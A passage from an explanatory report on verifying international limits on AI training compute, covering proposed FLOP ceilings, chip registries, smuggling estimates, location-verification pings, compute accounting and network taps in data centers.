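Self-reporting still helps, because it gives inspectors a list to check against. But a government that intends to cheat will also file a declaration that looks complete.

### How high are the proposed ceilings?

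How hard these checks are depends heavily on where a treaty sets the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a compute limit. The strictest of the four is the draft by Scher and colleagues. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), calls for a "compute pause button" that would let governments halt large training runs. The two most permissive are *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

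The last column of the table shows how many H100s a violator would need to reach the ceiling in 100 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring from | H100s needed to reach the ceiling in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | 2,900 |
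| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the amount of hardware a violator would have to hide. A secret project with 290,000 H100s would use about 2% of the world's early-2026 stock. One with 290 would be a small commercial installation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing sites when they have fewer than roughly 10,000 chips, so a site that small would probably escape them.

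A ceiling that is easy to verify also permits very large training runs. The record run, for Grok 4, used only about half of the 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre would allow. Their limit would therefore do little for a government that considers today's largest models dangerous.

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues needs some caution. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit, and Koopmanschap is likely to know because he co-wrote the proposal. But the proposal's section on thresholds mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure from regulatory proposals that would trigger closer scrutiny, which sounds more like a reporting trigger.

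Even two ceilings with the same number may differ in practice. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts every computation that led to a model, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If another AI model generated some of the inputs, the compute used to produce them counts too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. This would close the gap that the EU's guidelines leave for distillation, since a large model's compute would count toward the total for a small model trained on its outputs. Verifiers would also have to trace which earlier models contributed to a model, perhaps through several companies, before they could say whether it broke the rule.

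Miotti and Aguirre would also limit processing speed, Miotti to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Aguirre to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 10,000 H100s for Miotti and 100,000 for Aguirre. At 40% utilization, a developer would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under Miotti's limit and about 290 days under Aguirre's.

A speed limit therefore lengthens the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to finish a forbidden run. It is also simpler to check because inspectors can count the chips without knowing what they computed, a point Baker and colleagues make about ownership limits. The obvious way to cheat is to link several permitted clusters, so inspectors would still have to watch the connections between sites.

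None of this helps if nobody looks for undeclared chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would track where chips go but include no measure for detecting hidden facilities. They address the other claims a state would make, but not the claim that it has no hidden facilities, and a determined state would be most likely to exploit that gap.

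Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance, but they designed their methods for projects that use thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, so the conclusion does not automatically extend to a limit that low.

### The two tiers of the Scher draft

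The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains both a reporting duty and a ban, and it specifies how inspectors would check each, which shows what a treaty has to add to self-reporting. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP form the monitored tier. Before starting one, a state must report it to the technical body and submit all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total compute. The body's staff examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either group can veto the run or demand changes.

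Oversight continues during training. The developer must hand over intermediate versions of the model on request, as well as the finished one, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities. Developers in the monitored tier must therefore do far more than notify the European Commission, even though the tier starts at a thousandth of the European threshold.

The agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them free to download. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

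To make the limits enforceable, the draft controls hardware as well as training. Any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s counts as a covered cluster. Chips form one cluster if they share a location, work together, or are connected by a fast enough network. States would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and to register each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Even broken chips would still be counted until the technical body had certified their destruction.

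Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few individuals own that many. They calculated that 16 H100s, using 8-bit training at 50% utilization, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore enter the monitored tier without registering any chips, as they acknowledge, but could hardly reach the prohibited tier. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, the times would be about 18 days and five years.

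The registration threshold does less to protect the lower limit for existing models. By the same 8-bit estimate, 16 unregistered H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Their limited memory would rule out the largest models, but a patient violator could still train a smaller one further than the treaty allows without owning a cluster that must be registered.

The figures would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a training run just under the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is even harder for inspectors to observe than a data center.

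When the evidence is unclear, the draft treaty places the burden of proof on the party under inspection. If inspectors cannot tell whether a facility's AI chips are doing prohibited work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. A state that trains above the limits without authorization cannot defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose, because the treaty would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

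## Can the world's AI chips be counted and traced?

Chip accounting means tracking how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are, so that no one can use undeclared chips for a secret training run. No government has complete accounts, though outside researchers have made some good estimates. For four years, the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China has tested how well anyone can trace a chip after its sale.

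### From the factory to the data center

Counting is easiest at the factory, because so few companies make the essential parts. Besides ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's plants, a frontier AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor), which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative with comparable scale or yield. Inspectors at a packaging plant could count the finished chips and compare the count with memory deliveries. A plant that received enough memory for 100,000 chips but declared 90,000 would have to explain the difference.

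Koopmanschap and Barten propose that verifiers follow each new chip through testing and packaging until a monitored facility installs it. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and would halt production at any plant that verifiers could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough for now, because a secret plant able to make frontier chips would be too large and complex to build.

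Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI computing capacity in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. But one Huawei data center, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has nearly 80,000, far more than a violator would need to exceed the lower proposed ceilings.

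Once chips leave the factory, accounting for them depends on a registry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes one that would record each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the place or country where it is running. Every sale, move or scrapping would need a transfer report. The chips a company held at the start of a quarter, plus those it received, minus those it passed on or destroyed, should equal the chips on its premises at the end. If a distributor should have 2,500 chips and inspectors count 1,900, then 600 are missing. A violator would need only half that many to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in 100 days.

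Checking reports against physical chips takes a lot of work. Chip companies have sometimes had employees watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips.

A registry that starts at the factory also misses every chip sold before the registry existed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of those chips to be added through declarations that states make when they join an agreement. Verifiers would then have to look for any chips a state left out.

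Undeclared older chips would matter a little less over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew as fast, chips made after the registry began would account for 60% of it after one year and 84% after two. But undeclared older chips would still work. And if a treaty capped chip production, as the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would, older chips would remain a large part of the total for much longer.

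### How far outside researchers get

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. They call these units chips, but the totals appear to be H100-equivalents. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

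Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives these ownership estimates by dividing the chipmakers' revenue among buyers, using financial disclosures and analysts' reports, rather than by tracking individual chips. For instance, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, mainly because analysts had estimated roughly that share. The estimates exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and don't account for the weeks or months that chips can spend with server makers before anyone switches them on.

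The figures also show who owns the chips, not who uses them or where they are. When OpenAI rents chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes them to the cloud company that owns them, so a verifier would still have to find out who was training what on them.

Finding the sites is harder than finding the owners, although Epoch AI has made quick progress. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips at identified sites at 15%, a figure from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites. By 3 December 2026 the share had reached 46% (90% range 30% to 79%), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center map. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 96 sites.

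Many of the missing chips are probably in data centers smaller than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges that these could add up to a lot of computing power. If a data center just below that size had as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, it could hold more than 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in less than four days.

Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents without a named owner presumably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI expects that many belong to "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and others to data center projects supported by governments outside the United States. This gap in ownership data hardly matters for a reporting threshold, because Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator who wants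 to know where the largest training runs could take place therefore has only a few companies to ask.

The capacity without a named owner is far more than a violator would need to break a training ban. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would take 2,900 H100s, less than 0.1% of that capacity. Reaching the 10²⁷ FLOP ceilings that Miotti and Aguirre propose in the same time would take about 9%. Governments could track chips much better than Epoch AI, because they could compel chipmakers and distributors to hand over sales records. But an accounting error of 1% of the world's stock would still leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents missing. That is too few to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, but many times more than any of the lower ceilings requires.

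### Export controls as a test

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions and faces some of the same difficulties that a treaty's inspectors would. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual method to Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

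*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 466,000 physical chips. Many of these were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI counts them as about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's stock. The other two main estimates come from the Washington think tank CNAS and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

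| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The ranges are wide mostly because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of 375,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling and 3 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in that range plausible and uses 25% as its central guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then lowers its estimate to account for allegations that may be false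 or overstated.

Epoch AI also estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each one sells. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the alleged cases. The similar results from two methods with different inputs are reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on guesses about things nobody observed. Customs data are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

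Nvidia called the diversion "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic compute, in a statement that Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review. But by Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all AI compute in China.

Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports. A registry would make the same comparison between imports and chips on site, but here reporters made it, long after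 the chips had arrived.

Smaller flows are much harder to detect. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a September report from the research organization C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. The report also identified 50 shipments, worth a total of $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

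Those sums are tiny compared with the billions in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Kondi counted only chips named in the documents and considers the findings almost certainly an understatement. Purchases of 56 chips would not matter under a ban with a high ceiling, but inspectors would have to catch them under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets a registration threshold of 16 H100s.

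The record of chip smuggling under export controls is probably too pessimistic a guide to a treaty that both sides want to keep. Selling smuggled Nvidia chips is legal inside China, whereas a treaty would oblige the Chinese government to help stop the trade. There has also been no registry to check anyone's stock against. But the record is a fair guide to what happens when the receiving government does not cooperate, as would be the case if that government broke a ban.

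### Who stands behind the buyer

A chip can stay at its recorded location and still be used by someone the rules were meant to exclude. Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced American chips in data centers abroad, generally legally, and none of the smuggling estimates count those chips.

The Commerce Department has tried to close this route. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere (Quartz, 2026). On 16 November it announced a broader rule that restricts exports to data centers in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also requires data centers, foreign chip plants and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in those countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place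 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The rule also requires licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get them. Commerce issued the rule as "interim final", which let it skip the usual notice and comment period. The rule is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

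Checking who owns the buyer may be the hardest part. Kondi reports that Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends automated searches of corporate filings to find such links before a sale, but notes that the searches don't monitor the buyer afterwards.

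BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar thinks the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully fix these problems, so BIS would need companies or accredited auditors to do much of the checking. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that people will get around any single point of control and that the grey market is growing faster than the bodies meant to contain it. The November rule may show that regulators can adapt, but it came four years after the first controls.

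### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification, or checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, could reduce reliance on paperwork. Satellite positioning signals often fail to reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS found that someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that rely on nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers are also easy to manipulate.

IAPS prefers to measure delay. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message, or ping. The chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, which proves that the right chip is replying, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

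distance ≤ 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose a chip is registered as being in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city gets a reply from it in 10 milliseconds. Southern China is about 1,900 km away, and a signal through fiber would need at least 19 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip is not in China. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. A radio signal would travel faster than one through fiber, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still excludes China.

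A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because the network may be congested. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be anywhere within 3,000 km. The landmark servers therefore have to be near the data centers they check. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is well above the $1 million that IAPS's report gives for setting up and running a system for several years. However, a demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers, so the lower figure may be possible. Both figures are tiny compared with the price of the chips.

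The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and a computer in Malaysia could then answer on behalf of a chip in China. They propose identifying chips by tiny differences in their hardware, and in small tests they correctly recognized up to 100% of them.

Avellar also points out that a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse is switched off and cannot reply. An owner can also disconnect a chip. Officials would then know that a registered chip had stopped replying, which is a useful lead, but not where it was.

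IAPS believes that location checks combined with a registry would make large-scale faking impractical for most actors other than states. This would help export controls, since many smugglers are private dealers. Under a ban, the main worry is a state with engineers, its own fiber networks and plenty of time to work on the chips. Location checks also cannot detect chips that were never registered, or show what a chip in the right place is computing.

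### Pings or inspectors?

In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of checking chips' locations for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They reviewed physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner in October that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

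An inspector can direct a live video tour of a data center at little cost, but Avellar warns that the owner could stage the tour or generate the footage with AI.

The CSET researchers compared the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and pings, by modeling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This does not show that pings would catch most smuggling, and Feldgoise says that they have serious limitations. He also regards the amount of smuggling they would deter as unknowable. The amount that already goes undetected is uncertain too, and the estimated total depends heavily on whether half or nine tenths of smuggling is hidden.

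CSET would let companies start with any method that meets the four criteria, and would use physical inspections mainly to follow up suspicious cases. Avellar proposes a similar arrangement, with pings as the first check and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

Feldgoise says enforcement cannot prevent smuggling completely, and its aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. Location checks fit that aim well, but they would have to do much more to support a ban that fails if even one secret training run takes place.

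### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering requiring location checks for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defense bill, which almost always becomes law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

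The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, twice as long as the original bill did. Either a ping system or periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence. The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

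The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do what the bill requires, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The company already sells software that can show which country a chip is in, and according to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, its documents describe the necessary key as already built into its processors. The claim that tracking is technically infeasible looks weak, at least for a system meant to catch ordinary smugglers.

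Industry groups also fear that foreign customers will avoid chips they associate with surveillance. Nvidia has warned against backdoors and "kill switches", functions that would let somebody disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the text rules out any reading that would require kill switches or location-based blocking. Customers with data centers cut off from the internet could choose on-site audits instead.

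The legal assurance may not satisfy foreign governments. Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in the summer of 2025 to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Buyers have few alternatives to Nvidia while Huawei makes so few chips, but that could change.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a better objection, which is that a chip's location doesn't show who controls it or how it is used. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. Supporters can fairly answer that location checks are meant to catch chips that have moved. Ownership checks and data center inspections are needed to find out who controls a chip and what it is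 used for.

The bill would provide only part of the chip registry that a future training ban would need. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. But the bill covers only chips sent to, or moved within, foreign countries. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, and Chinese inspectors would want to count those chips first.

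## What can inspectors establish inside a known data center?

A chip registry can show that 10,000 chips are in a particular building, but inspectors still have to find out what the chips computed there. The usual method is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The owner keeps a record of what the chips did, and a verifier checks that the record is true. The owner then has to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

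### From the chip count to the balance

Inspectors first count the chips, compare serial numbers with the owner's declaration and look for signs of tampering. They then seal the servers or install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed between visits. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says that inspectors with physical access could do all this almost immediately with current technology.

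*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. The strictest kind of audit would add destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed that standard did not yet consider it feasible.

The owner next hands over the logs, which list each job, the chips it ran on and the time it took. Inspectors then check a random sample of the entries and add up the chip-hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners of declared clusters to declare this information and accept continuous on-site verification. Cloud companies could draw on their billing records, and Avellar would have them report each customer's total FLOP twice a year.

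Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the inspection covers 90 days. Apart from the total, the figures in this balance are invented.

| Use of the chips | Chip-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (10,000 chips × 90 days) | 900,000 | 100% |
| Switched off or under repair | 45,000 | 5% |
| Serving customers (inference) | 630,000 | 70% |
| Declared training runs below the ceiling | 180,000 | 20% |
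| Unexplained | 45,000 | 5% |

At 40% utilization, the 45,000 unexplained chip-days could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cautious inspector would assume that a cheater runs the chips at their full 16-bit speed, which gives 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In both cases the site passes under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP but fails under the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. To pass under the lower ceiling when the inspector assumes full speed, the owner would have to leave fewer than 11,600 chip-days unexplained, or 1.3% of the site's capacity.

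Inspectors also have to carry the remainder forward from one quarter to the next and add it up across sites. If 5% of one site's capacity went unexplained every quarter, the total would exceed 290,000 chip-days in the seventh quarter, enough for a 10²⁵ run at 40% utilization. Seven such sites working together would reach that total in one quarter. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large run.

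The explained rows matter even more than the unexplained one. If the owner overstated the inference work by 10%, the false entries would cover 63,000 chip-days, more than the whole unexplained row. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared job ran and that it needed as many chip-days as the log shows. Baker and colleagues list the second task, estimating how efficiently a given workload could run on a given cluster, as an open research problem.

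### How many entries to check

Nobody can check every entry in the log of a large data center. If a share f of the entries is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each check misses the false entries with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of entries that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
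|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The length of the log hardly matters, so 299 checks work about as well on a billion entries as on a hundred thousand. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to records of network traffic. They calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting in 0.1% of the records.

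A large forbidden run must take up a sizable share of the log. On the example site, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would use 32% of all chip-days, so a random sample of eight would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. The same chance would require 92 checks for a 10²⁴ FLOP run and about 9,300 for a 10²² FLOP run, the size at which Scher and colleagues want oversight to begin.

These figures assume that inspectors sample chip-days. If they sampled jobs instead, they could easily miss a job that used a third of the site's capacity, because it could be just one entry among a thousand. They must also choose the sample after the owner has committed to the log, or the owner could alter the entries they were going to check.

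The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If it does so only half the time, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299 to detect a falsehood rate of 1%. Checks can also wrongly flag honest entries. If this happens to 1% of honest entries, 299 checks of an entirely honest log will produce about three false alarms.

### Shavit's training transcripts

Much of the later work on checking logs builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. Shavit wanted to make every chip carry evidence of the training it had taken part in. The scheme works as follows:

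1. At random moments, firmware on the chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and finding other data that give the same string is practically impossible.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the random seed, the training data in order and copies of the whole model from various stages.
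3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of a run that leads to the weights in the snapshot.
5. The verifier tests whether the transcript is genuine and calculates from it how much compute the run used.

The scheme relies on the enormous number of values that weights can take. Even a single chip's share of a large model contains millions or billions of numbers, all of which depend on the earlier training. A developer should therefore find it very hard to pass off a snapshot from a forbidden run as part of a harmless one.

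Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. The chance that inspecting a random chip reveals the run is 95% multiplied by the share of the owner's chips that took part. A 10²⁵ run spread over a year would occupy about 317 of the example site's 10,000 chips at full speed, so each inspection would have a 3% chance of revealing it. By Shavit's formula, inspecting about 75 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end.

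The number of inspections needed rises with the owner's stock of chips and falls with the size of the run. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit estimates that catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 770 inspections a year. To catch a GPT-3-sized run (3 × 10²³ FLOP), inspectors would have to examine 24,300 chips, almost a quarter of the stock. These guarantees apply only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot can't reveal a violation until the run has passed the limit. A verifier can compensate by using half the real limit in the calculation.

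The scheme needs chips with firmware that the owner cannot alter, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs should have produced snapshots. Until somebody finds one, inspectors would have to exempt some chips and would learn nothing about them from the scheme.

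The hardest open problem is recognizing a forged transcript. Researchers had already broken earlier methods for proving who trained a model, and those methods assumed a weaker opponent. A government that has carried out a forbidden run knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit saw one advantage for the verifier, since the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting faked code and data as an unsolved problem.

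### Running part of the work again

Inspectors test a training transcript mainly by repeating some of the training. They pick two saved versions of the model, for example a few hundred training steps apart, train the earlier one on the data in the transcript, and compare the result with the later one. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat only a few random segments. They can check inference in a similar way by giving the declared model a recorded question and comparing its answer with the recorded one.

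Repeated training runs seldom match exactly. Computers round off numbers, and large clusters do not always add them in the same order, so small differences build up during training. The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a forgery within that tolerance could pass.

Inference has become easier to repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They also point to software, released by DeepSeek in 2026 with its V4 model, that keeps results identical even when the grouping changes. An owner who uses such software and logs the settings can no longer blame rounding if a repeated run gives a different result.

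Inspectors can re-run a declared job to check that it produces the declared result, but this does not show that the chips did nothing else. A data center's owner might answer every customer's question as declared and use the spare time between questions for training. To rule that out, inspectors need evidence that does not come from the owner's logs.

### Network taps

Inspectors may be able to use the traffic on the data center's cables as evidence. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, to go on every line between a data center and the outside world. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier, while the owner stores the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the owner to bring the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner has changed the data, its hash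 will no longer match.

The design uses passive splitters, simple optical parts that divide a beam of light, to give both sides a copy of the signal, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the owner has not altered them.

A tap at the edge of the site is meant to make the results of secret training hard to get out, not to detect the training directly. It only works if guards and sensors ensure there is no other connection. Even then, somebody could hide a little information in the model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fully repeatable inference would reduce the leak, because the verifier could detect smaller deviations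 in the answers.

Taps on the cables between chips would provide more direct evidence, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Proving from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Cankaya and colleagues have tested parts of their design in software but have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

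*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published online for criticism, combines taps with random checks and physical guarding. Its author wants records detailed enough to identify every use of a model, because a total in FLOP would not show, for instance, whether somebody used an approved model for a banned purpose. Verifying a training ceiling requires much less detail.

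### Current probes and power meters

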